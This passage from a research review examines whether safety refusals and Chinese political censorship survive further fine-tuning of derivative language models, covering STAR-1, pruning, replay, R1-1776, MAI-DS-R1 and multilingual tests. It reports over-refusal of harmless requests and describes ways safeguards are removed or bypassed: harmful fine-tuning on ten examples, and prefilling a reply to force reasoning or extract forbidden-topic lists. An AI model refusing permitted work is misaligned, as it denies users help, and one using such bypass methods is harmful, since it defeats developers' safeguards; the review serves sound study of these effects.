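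Wang and colleagues also trained three ordinary instruct models on the examples, and repeated the training with the reasoning removed, leaving only the final answers. The table shows the percentage of safe replies, averaged over four test sets.

| Starting model | Before | After STAR-1 | After STAR-1, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
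| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The models in each pair were 29 to 46 points apart before the training and within 4 points of each other after the full version. The full version was enough to produce most of the safe replies even when the starting model didn't already give them, so either the earlier safety training or the added training alone would have produced many of the instruct models' refusals. After the answers-only version, the instruct models were still ahead by 8 to 41 points, so the starting model mattered a great deal. Their earlier safety training may not fully explain this lead, because examples without reasoning are also unfamiliar in form to a model that has learned to reason before it answers.

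The content of the examples mattered much more than their number. Training the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models, raised its share of safe replies from 45.4% to 67.1%. Training it on all 40,000 raised the share only to 70.6%, while training it on STAR-1 raised it to 93.3%.

The safety training also made the models refuse some harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, two of the STAR-1 models avoided over-refusal only 68.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless lookalike requests to the training data, that figure rose to 78.1%, but the share of safe replies on the main tests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

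### When added training restores refusals

STAR-1 shows that added training can make a model refuse harmful requests, but not whether the training taught the model something new or revived something it already had. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue for revival in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. They propose that training a model to reason makes its reasoning mechanisms so active that they mask its safety mechanisms without erasing them.

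The researchers first added safety text to the prompt in three ways, without changing the model's weights. On JailbreakBench, the share of harmful answers from the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model fell from 33% to between 17% and 27%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it fell from 29% to as little as 1%. The same text reduced the model's score on school maths from 88% to between 75% and 81%. This trade-off between safety and reasoning led the researchers to suspect that one was suppressing the other.

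They then pruned the model by removing connections that seemed to matter for reasoning. They scored each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the strength of the signals passing through it, and removed those in the top 40% on reasoning problems unless they were also in the top 30% on safety examples. The pruned models gave clearly fewer harmful answers, whereas removing a random 20% of connections made no difference. Since pruning adds no new information, the ability to refuse must already have been in the weights.

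The evidence that reasoning was masking it is weaker. The researchers spared the connections that mattered for safety in their main pruning, but not in the random pruning they compared it with. A fairer control would have removed random connections while sparing the same ones. Heavy pruning can also damage all of a model's answers, and a garbled reply to a harmful request may count as safe.

Li and colleagues based a repair method on this finding. They train a small adapter to make the model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of its pruned version, and to keep its activations on reasoning problems unchanged. They report large safety improvements for four reasoning models and one medical model, with little loss of the skills the models were built for. The method needs harmful requests but no examples of good refusals.

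The hidden refusals may not come from an upstream developer's safety training. Li and colleagues state that the R1-Distill models did not start from safety-trained models. If that is right, the refusals came from pretraining or from the R1 outputs that DeepSeek used as training data. Latif and colleagues brought back many of VibeThinker-3B's refusals by training it on 30 prompts. Results like this suggest that the model already had most of what it needed to refuse, but they don't show whose training put it there.

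### When added training erodes refusals

Researchers have known since 2023 that further training can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Experiments by a group from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM established this, and Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises them. Training on ten harmful examples was enough to override many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat. Training on popular harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, but less. After the harmful training, the models helped with kinds of request that the examples had not covered. The group concluded that the training had broadly removed the safeguards and exposed behaviour they had suppressed, rather than teaching the models each new kind of harm.

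Harmless training can remove much of a model's inherited safety without removing all of it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares instruct models built for the study from Llama 2 7B, with and without safety data. The version trained with 7,774 safety examples gave harmful answers to 3.3% of harmful requests, and the version trained with none did so for 63.3%. After identical training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the figures were 32.3% and 55.3%. The gap had shrunk from 60 points to 23, so harmless training had undone more than half of the effect of the original safety data.

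The paper's main claim is that refusals weaken more when the new data resembles the upstream safety data. With 5,000 safety examples, the rate of harmful answers after Alpaca training was 44.7% when the examples were those most similar to Alpaca and 39.7% when they were the least similar. This effect was small and not entirely consistent, since with 1,000 examples a random selection led to more harmful answers than the most similar one. Increasing the number of randomly selected safety examples from 1,000 to 5,000 had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 56.3% to 41.3%.

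The new task also matters. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave another version of Llama 2 7B their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, was 66.0% after school maths and 46.4% after programming, but only 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The last figure may be misleading if the model answered harmful requests with a label, much as the models of Vishnubhotla and colleagues answered with single letters.

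Researchers trained all of these models for their experiments, whereas Han and Takahashi examined models that other people had published. They started from about 2,700 derivatives of small models on Hugging Face, filtered them by documentation and chose a varied selection by hand. They compared each derivative with the instruct model of its family on 15 benchmarks, five of which measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote.

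The average loss of safety was smaller than the laboratory experiments might suggest. For eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family, it was 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. That average includes Meta's pretrained model, which is not a derivative of the instruct version and scored 17.5 points below it. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B were on average 0.7 points safer than the original, four of Llama-3.1-8B were 1.4 points safer, and four of Qwen3.5-27B were 2.3 points less safe.

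The averages hide large differences in both directions. Among the Llama-3.2-1B models, Vikhr-Instruct was 6.2 points safer than the instruct model and Aegis-SFT-DPO was 14.2 points less safe. Aegis-SFT-DPO scored fairly close to the pretrained model on all four of the audit's measures, so it may have started from that model and never had Meta's refusal training. One Qwen3-1.7B derivative became 18.5 points safer but scored 29.7 points worse on over-refusal, so it seems to have become more reluctant to answer requests of any kind.

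Several features of the audit make its small average losses hard to interpret. The models were not selected at random, and some unsafe ones were included deliberately. One of these, a version of Llama-3.2-1B with its refusals removed, lost only 1.9 points. Either the removal had failed or the tests missed much of the difference. The instruct model scored just 55.8 out of 100, so it had less safety to lose. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of answers, and the majority sometimes marked a reply that opened with a clear refusal as harmful. The audit is better evidence that public derivatives vary widely in safety than that they lose little of it on average.

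### Refusals learned in pretraining last longer

If refusals are fragile because developers add them late, adding them earlier might make them more durable. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *native safety* for safety that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through later fine-tuning. They compared SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining, with SafeLM-1.7B, a model of the same design. SafeLM's developers had scored the web pages in its pretraining data for risk, rewritten the moderately unsafe ones as safer text, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and educational articles. Both models then received the same safety post-training.

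Before being trained on a set of harmless maths problems, SafeLM and SmolLM2 looked almost equally safe, with average attack success rates of 0.16% and 2.58%. After one pass through the problems, the rates were 0.80% for SafeLM and 14.16% for SmolLM2. Two upstream models can therefore refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate on release, yet pass on very different amounts of that refusal behaviour to their derivatives.

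This came with a large loss of general ability. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four general tests, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2. On two of them, both multiple-choice, it did little better than guessing. These low scores also weaken the comparison, because a model that can barely answer ordinary questions may be unable to give harmful help that a judge would count.

Shang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using SafeLM to teach safety to more capable models. The new model writes its own reply to a safety prompt, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those SafeLM would have given. SmolLM2 trained this way had an attack success rate of 5.16% after the maths training, and its general scores did not fall. Training it on replies that SafeLM had written did not work, and left the rate at 15.47%. Using an ordinary safety-trained model as the teacher gave 15.82%. The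 method seems to have worked both because the teacher had learned safety in pretraining and because it corrected the new model's own mistakes.

The method also helped larger models from another family, though less. After the maths training, Llama-3-8B's attack success rate was 11.86% with the method and 16.66% with ordinary safety training. The case closest to a commercial derivative began with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which handles images as well as text. After standard safety fine-tuning, learning to answer science questions raised its attack success rate from 0% to 33.26%. When the safety fine-tuning also used SafeLM's guidance, the rate rose to 8.82%.

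When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, the version of SmolLM2 trained with SafeLM as its teacher was no safer than one with ordinary safety training. SafeLM itself remained much safer than both. The method also requires a safety-pretrained teacher and prompts from that teacher's pretraining data. Only one such teacher was available, and most labs that build on other developers' models have neither the teacher nor the prompts.

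### Keeping inherited refusals

Researchers call the mixing of safety examples into later training *replay*, and it works very well when the original safety data is available. Alssum and colleagues had that data because they had done the safety training themselves. In their most reliable method, the lab stores a few safety prompts together with the raw scores, *z*, that the safe model gave to each possible next token. It then trains the model to reduce:

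$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2$$

The first term measures errors on the new task. The second measures how far the model's current scores on the stored prompts, *f_θ(x)*, have drifted from the old ones, and λ sets the second term's weight. With 250 stored examples, the attack success rate after maths training was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% without protection. Maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, the attack success rate was 2.3%. But the model then refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked sensitive, while the unprotected model refused 1.3%.

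A second lab rarely has the original safety examples, so Fang, Zhou and Chen (*GR-SAP*, 2026) had the upstream model write substitutes. They prompted it to produce safety-related requests, then collected its replies. A separate safety model checked the replies, and the researchers replaced unsafe ones with refusals. These examples made up 10% of the training data for five harmless tasks. On average, adding them reduced the share of harmful answers from 6.28% to 0.58% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 45.54% to 13.68% for Mistral 7B Instruct, and from 16.41% to 10.70% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

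OLMo 2 is the only model in the study whose original safety data is public. For this model, the substitutes did as well as the original data, with 0.50% harmful answers compared with 0.60%. But the figure was only 0.95% without any replay, so this is a weak test because there was little loss of safety for either dataset to prevent.

The method is also probably better described as new safety training, aimed at the upstream model's own weak points, than as a way to preserve existing behavior. When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama 3's own replies without correcting them, harmful answers fell only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Leaving out the unsafe replies reduced the figure to 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals reduced it to 0.58%. Nearly all the benefit for Llama 3 came from the corrections, which taught the model to refuse requests it had previously answered.

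Public safety datasets are a riskier substitute. Mixing in examples from BeaverTails raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers to 31.60% and Qwen2.5's from 16.41% to 42.21%, and it made OLMo 2 much less safe. Aegis, another public dataset, helped three of the four models but raised OLMo 2's rate from 0.95% to 2.53%. More replay can also make a model less safe. When the share of synthetic safety data in Llama 3's maths training rose from 10% to 30%, its rate of harmful answers on one difficult test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

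Other methods need the upstream model but no safety training data from its developer. Han and Takahashi used public test prompts to calculate a safety direction from each family's instruct model, then built it into the derivatives' weights without further training. Derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B became 8.5 points safer on average, more than the 4.9 points they had lost, and scored 2.1 points worse on over-refusal. The same change also made the instruct model safer, so some of the gain was new strictness rather than recovered refusals.

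Alssum and colleagues tested a method that keeps the model's internal activations close to the upstream model's while it learns the new task. After harmless maths training, the method kept the attack success rate to 2.7% and caused little over-refusal, but maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 20.4%. It still worked when a tenth of the new data was harmful. When the harmful share reached a fifth, the attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for the method with stored safety examples.

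## Does political censorship in the upstream model survive the added training?

Chinese-developed models provide the best-documented test of whether added training can remove inherited behaviour. Their political censorship is easier to trace to the original developer than refusals of harmful requests, which both that developer and the lab adding training usually want. An American or Japanese lab has no reason to teach its model that Taiwan has always belonged to China, so a derivative that gives this answer almost certainly inherited it. Several labs have also tried to train the censorship away and published their results. Training aimed at the censorship seems to remove most of it, at least on the topics the labs tested, while training for other purposes has much less predictable effects.

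Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found substantially higher refusal rates in models developed in China than in models from elsewhere. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe the rules that Chinese developers work under. Since August 2023, any generative AI service open to the public in China has had to uphold "socialist core values" and avoid content that damages the national image or undermines national unity. To pass under official criteria from February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers must also exclude state-censored information from their training data.

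Because of these rules, the upstream developer may have trained its model to refuse some questions, which further training can undo, or may have left the facts out of pretraining, in which case a second lab would have to supply them. The problem in DeepSeek-R1 seems to be mainly trained refusal, since simple tricks get the model to discuss most of the subjects it normally avoids.

### Filters, refusals and set answers

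A chat service can censor through the model itself, which may refuse, or through separate software that blocks the request or the reply. A lab that downloads the weights doesn't get that software, so a model built from them can inherit only the censorship in the weights.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 still censors when people run it on their own computers. They used an archive of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet to draw up 96 sensitive categories, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped every question that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. They also had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category, and R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories.

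Most of this censorship took the form of set answers rather than refusals. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on 97.3% of the 10,030 questions it skipped the reasoning and gave a set answer in line with official policy, for example that Taiwan has "always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". It explicitly refused only 2.7%. A test that looked for phrases such as "I cannot" would have missed nearly all of the censorship, and a derivative that had lost the refusals but kept the set answers could pass it.

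Other tests of Chinese models show a similar mixture. In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark that tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

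The same model can also censor a question in different ways. In August 2026, the Japan Institute of International Affairs put 15 yes-or-no questions to nine AI models, ten times each in three languages. One asked about serious human rights abuses in Xinjiang. As the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, reports, Moonshot's Kimi refused to answer all ten times in Japanese and all ten times in English, but in Chinese it denied the abuses nine times out of ten. A count of refusals would make Kimi look least censored in Chinese, where it was most misleading. (The models cited web pages in this test, so the result does not show what is in Kimi's weights alone.)

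Researchers can also mistake ordinary safety refusals for censorship. Before building their own set of questions, Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on topics that are sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which is unlikely to follow Chinese censorship rules, declined about 83% of them because many were harmful requests that involved China. A derivative that refuses such prompts may simply have good safety training.

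### Changing only the country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) avoids much of this confusion by changing only the setting of each request. The experiment used 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, which differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. The table shows the percentage of the English requests that each group of models explicitly refused.

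| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The four Chinese models refused the Chinese version of a request more than three times as often as the foreign version. General caution about politics can't explain this, because it would make a model refuse all three versions equally often. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user to official channels instead.

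Comparing developers directly gives a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues also tested political and non-political harmful requests of similar severity, and the gap between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political ones. But when they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in every possible way, 24% of the assignments gave a difference at least that large. The estimate also depended heavily on which American models they included.

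The refusals followed a pattern found in Chinese internet censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 53.7% of requests to organise even when the activity supported the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. They probably didn't confuse criticism with organising, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, the three that completed the task labelled 95.2% of the critical ones correctly as non-mobilising. A second lab that built its training data only from the subjects Chinese censors care about most would therefore miss some of what the models refuse.

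The country swap shows clearly what Chinese models treat differently, but less clearly whether the restrictions are in the weights or in a provider's filter. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals and could not separate them from the model's own. Their best evidence about weights is the bottom row of the table, since anyone can download those two models. Together they refused the Chinese version 14.6 points more often than the foreign one. But one of the two is Meta's Llama, and the American models in the row above also refused more often when the request concerned China, so some of the difference may not come from Chinese rules. The tests of R1 are better evidence that such behaviour can be in the weights.

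A lab that has both its derivative and the upstream model could run the same 216 prompts on each without any filter. If the difference between the Chinese and foreign versions disappeared in the derivative, this would be much stronger evidence that the added training had removed the censorship than a lower refusal rate, which could also mean that the model had become less cautious about everything.

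### R1-1776: training on the censored topics

The American search company Perplexity made R1-1776 by training DeepSeek-R1 further. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, built a multilingual dataset of 40,000 prompts about them, and trained the model on it. Perplexity claimed that this removed the censorship and preserved R1's reasoning ability.

Naseh and colleagues tested the first claim by sending all 10,030 of their censored questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service, and found no refusals or set answers. This is stronger evidence than Perplexity's own tests because Perplexity did not choose the questions, though its 300 topics probably overlapped heavily with the 96 categories.

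They also got the original R1 to answer without retraining it. Since R1 usually skips its reasoning when it censors, they started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", and repeated the phrase if the model still produced none. This worked on 97.86% of the questions. In most of the failures, the model reasoned at length and then refused. The method resembles the prefill attacks on ordinary safety training, and its success suggests that R1's censorship also depends heavily on how the reply begins.

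The answers obtained this way seem to have been more accurate than R1-1776's. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate 58.17% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. According to GPT-4.1 he was neither, and the original R1 did not make these mistakes. The comparison doesn't measure how often either model was wrong, and the judges may have favored R1's style. But it shows that R1 already had a great deal of information about the subjects it avoided, and Perplexity's training may have made the model more willing to answer and slightly less reliable.

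### MAI-DS-R1: fewer political refusals, more safety refusals

Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 also started from DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft wanted the model to answer questions that R1 blocked and to refuse harmful requests more reliably, two aims that could easily have conflicted. It trained the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples of its own, covering topics where R1 had shown bias, and 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from the public dataset behind Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

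DeepSeek-R1 itself reportedly generated the uncensored answers in the training data. This could work because R1 usually answers once it starts reasoning, as Naseh and colleagues found in their experiments. A lab could therefore collect good answers from R1, discard any that were still censored, and train the model to give such answers without prompting. The added training would mostly teach the model when to use knowledge it already had.

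Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages and reports that 99.3% of samples were unblocked, the same share as for R1-1776. (The model card says "blocked", but the surrounding text makes clear that Microsoft means unblocked.) MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1-1776 on a scale of 0 to 4 for how well the answers addressed the question.

Neither measure can show that the censorship is completely gone, because the first measures only whether the model responds and the second whether the response is relevant. A fluent answer that presented only Beijing's view could score well on both. Microsoft states that the model may retain biases from the original R1, and the published figures do not show how much political bias remains.

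To test responses to harmful requests, Microsoft used 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public test set covering subjects such as chemical weapons, cybercrime and harassment. It reports that MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776. Training can therefore reduce political refusals and increase safety refusals in the same model.

Microsoft did not publish results for versions trained on only one of the two sets of examples, so each set's effect is unclear. The 110,000 Tulu safety examples could have made the model more cautious about politics too, and the other 350,000 examples could have offset that. Those 350,000 examples could also have weakened the safety behavior inherited from R1, as even harmless training often does, and the Tulu examples could have more than made up for the loss.

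Microsoft also found that R1-1776 had become significantly worse at solving maths problems in Chinese with step-by-step reasoning, while MAI-DS-R1 had not. It rated MAI-DS-R1 about equal to R1 and slightly better than R1-1776 on general knowledge and reasoning overall. Microsoft was comparing its own model with a competitor's, but the maths result is plausible because Perplexity had trained R1-1776 to change how it answers in several languages, and such training can easily affect unrelated tasks in the same languages.

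### Namazu: making answers more neutral

Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company, makes its Namazu models by training open models for Japanese users. It says this training also "reduced geopolitical bias". On one upstream model, the training reportedly cut refusals on sensitive questions from 72% to nearly zero.

The current version of Namazu starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, one of the models in the country-swap experiment. Sakana AI adapted it to Japanese business use with in-house data and tuned it to make fewer unnecessary refusals on certain topics and give less biased answers. To measure the effect, Sakana AI built FairPoliticsQA, which scores whether answers stay neutral or lean towards a particular country's values. Kimi K2.6 scored 34.10% and Namazu scored 56.30%.

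This is a large improvement, and the test measures something that refusal counts and relevance scores miss. But if the score is the share of neutral answers, Namazu still failed to give a neutral answer to more than four in ten questions. Getting a model to answer seems much easier than making its answers neutral. This may be because refusals tend to follow a few fixed patterns, whereas a slant can affect the choice of facts, the wording and the conclusion of every answer.

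The score is also hard to interpret because Sakana AI both designed the test and trained the model. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a neutral answer to a question about a territorial dispute, and a Japanese company's view of the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, might not seem neutral elsewhere. Results for a few American and European models would show whether 56.30% is ordinary or still unusually low. Sakana AI attributes the increase partly to better knowledge of Japan, which suggests that the test measures more than political bias.

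Sakana AI is also developing a model series called Sawara, which it will pretrain itself instead of adapting someone else's model. The company says this will give it full control over the model, and it plans to start pretraining a small version in December 2026. Pretraining its own model avoids any censorship in an upstream model's weights, but some could still enter through the pretraining data.

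### Derivatives whose makers were not targeting censorship

Perplexity, Microsoft and Sakana AI all tried to change how their models handle political subjects. Most labs that build on a Chinese model have other goals, such as improving its Japanese. Ito and Takaguchi tested what happens to censorship in such models. By the end of July 2025, they had found 19 open models that Japanese companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek models, with about 133,500 downloads in total.

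The researchers tested four derivatives of Qwen, along with 17 Chinese models and four versions of Meta's Llama. Their 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers meet the official requirements. The questions covered the overthrow of the state, damage to national security and image, and threats to national unity. The researchers asked them in Chinese and searched each answer for set phrases, including "I cannot answer" and "as an AI language model".

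The Chinese models refused or hedged on 40.7% of the questions on average, the derivatives on 11.7% and the Llama models on 5.8%. The four derivatives varied widely, at 0%, 0%, 11% and 35.7%, and the highest was close to the Chinese average. Their low average therefore does not show that ordinary retraining reliably removes the censorship.

The two derivatives with refusals also gave slanted answers. One answer, to a question about supporting division within Taiwan's democratic movement, cited China's constitution and called Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". The phrase search would miss answers like these unless they contained a listed phrase, so 11% and 35.7% may understate how much these models inherited.

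Ito and Takaguchi could not explain why the four derivatives differed so much, because the developers had trained all of them further on Japanese text in broadly similar ways. The models they were built on may partly explain the difference. The researchers' list of Japanese derivatives includes some built on pretrained Qwen models and at least one built on an instruct version, and only the instruct version would have carried Alibaba's full refusal training. The researchers did not name the four models they tested, so readers cannot check this explanation from the published results.

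Without the names, readers also cannot compare each derivative with its own upstream model. That comparison matters because the Qwen models ranged from 29.7% to 67.0%. A derivative that scores 35.7% has lost about half of the behaviour if its upstream model scored 67%, but none if the upstream model scored 30%.

Some of the refusals may not be political. Several questions asked for help with spreading false information or inflaming public opinion, which many developers train their models to refuse. Llama 2 13B refused 21.3% of the questions, a higher rate than three of the four derivatives, although Meta did not train it to uphold socialist core values. Baichuan 7B, one of the Chinese models, refused none. A lab that wants to avoid inherited censorship should therefore test the upstream model it plans to use, since the developer's country does not reliably predict how a particular model will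 behave.

### Finding refusals that nobody thought to test

A lab can remove censorship on every topic in its test set and still miss topics it never considered. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that does not need a list of topics in advance. It makes the model generate topics it might refuse, then checks each one.

The method starts with a single phrase, "a sensitive topic", and repeats three steps:

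1. The researchers ask the model about the phrase and prefill its reply with an opening such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". They keep the first ten items that the model adds.
2. They translate any Chinese items into English and remove duplicates.
3. For each new item, they have the model write six requests about it and then try to answer them. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half, they count the topic as refused and use it to start another round.

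The third step matters because a model made to produce a list may invent items. It also catches refusals that depend on the kind of request rather than its subject. An earlier version that inserted each topic into a standard question missed many of these refusals.

Rager and colleagues first tried the method on Tulu 3, because the Allen Institute has published the examples that taught this model to refuse. The method found about 83% of the 36 kinds of refusal in the training data, while asking the model what it refuses found 77%. The difference was much greater for a censored model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Asked what it refused, the model listed crimes, weapons and other ordinary safety topics, but no Chinese political subjects. The method found refusals about Taiwan, human rights, COVID-19, the Chinese political system and several other sensitive topics.

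Llama-3.3-70B, the upstream model for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, did not refuse the Chinese political topics. DeepSeek's training must therefore have introduced the distilled model's refusals, most likely through R1's outputs.

Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, which Rager and colleagues describe as an attempt to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's Llama-based model. At 16-bit precision, it answered questions on all the Chinese political topics they had identified. When they quantized it to 8 bits, it refused ten groups of topics. The 16-bit version described the protests when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and refused in almost the same words as the original R1.

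Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's commercial service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the quantized model, although the company had tested the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same service, perhaps because they tested it after the fix or used the full-sized R1-1776.

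Rager and colleagues did not establish why quantization brought the refusals back. Rounding the weights may have cancelled some of the small changes that Perplexity's training had made, leaving the model closer to DeepSeek's original. It could also have damaged the model in another way that made the refusals more likely. In either case, Perplexity's training had suppressed the censorship without removing it, since rounding adds no information about Chinese politics. The same may be true of other derivatives, and many people run quantized copies, so a lab should test the files that people will use.

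The method requires control over the start of the reply, which many commercial services don't allow. It is designed to find refusals, so it can miss the slanted answers that make up most of R1's censorship. It also can't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from something else.

Skipped reasoning is an unreliable sign of censorship. In a sample of 300 replies from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, half of them refusals, the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. It also did so in many short, harmless answers, so only 60% of the replies without reasoning were refusals. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three.

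### When censorship passes through text

R1-Distill-Llama-70B shows that censorship can pass from a teacher model to a student through distillation, but it is less clear how often this happens. Naseh and colleagues asked six R1-Distill models, including this one, their 10,030 questions and found censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of the replies. R1-Distill-Llama-70B censored about 15 replies. Most of the censored replies across the six models were about Tiananmen Square.

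This is hard to reconcile with the long list of refused topics that Rager and colleagues found in the same model. The two groups used different questions and definitions of refusal. Small differences in setup could also matter, because making an R1 model begin its reasoning often prevents the censorship, and some software does this automatically. Until someone runs both sets of questions under the same conditions, the safest conclusion is that these models contain some of R1's censorship but do not show it consistently.

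DeepSeek's choice of training data may explain why the student inherited so little of R1's censorship. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples from R1, mostly for reasoning tasks such as maths and programming. A maths problem gives R1 nothing to censor, so most of the samples would contain no censorship for the student to copy. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a few censored replies may have slipped in.

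To test how many censored examples it takes to make a model censor, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus varying numbers of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With ten of these replies added, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the ten examples were explicit refusals instead of official statements, it censored 98.5%, probably because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn than a variety of statements.

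The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics, although all the added examples were about Taiwan. On science questions, the model increasingly answered without showing its reasoning. A lab that checked only scores on standard reasoning tests would have missed these problems, because the scores barely suffered. The model trained with 30 censored examples solved 81.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 84.6% for the model trained with none, and it did slightly better on two other tests.

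The student in this experiment was a Chinese instruct model, so the 30 examples may have strengthened political refusals it already had. Repeating the experiment with Llama would show whether it takes more examples to create the behaviour in a model that never had it.

CTGT, an AI vendor, tested the opposite case by training OpenAI's gpt-oss on finance data from DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that none of the censorship passed to the student. This fits the explanation based on topics, since ordinary finance questions rarely call for any mention of Tiananmen Square or Taiwan's status. Models sometimes pick up traits from unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning, but researchers have seen it mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, and these two models did not.

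The topics in the training data are therefore the best available explanation for the different results. Naseh and colleagues changed only the number of censored examples and saw a very large effect, which is good evidence that those examples caused it. CTGT's result is weaker evidence because its teacher and student models both differed from those in the other studies, and gpt-oss may be harder to influence. A second run with 30 censored replies about Taiwan mixed into the finance data would show which explanation is right.

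## What happens in languages the added training left out?

Most safety datasets are largely in English, but people can use the finished model in any language it understands. In languages the safety examples left out, a derivative's safety depends on how far the added training carries over and on what the upstream model could already do in those languages.

In each language, three things can change separately: how well the model understands and writes the language, whether it refuses harmful requests in it, and whether it replies in the language of the question. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in 12 European languages. The model gave harmful answers to at most 2% of harmful requests, but its refusals were nearly always in English, so a Slovak speaker who knew no English would be unable to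 read them.

A model can also refuse harmful requests much less reliably in one language than in another. In the same tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the English requests and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. English is not always the safest language, though. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 English requests into 59 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations harmfully.

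### Ability comes mostly from the upstream model

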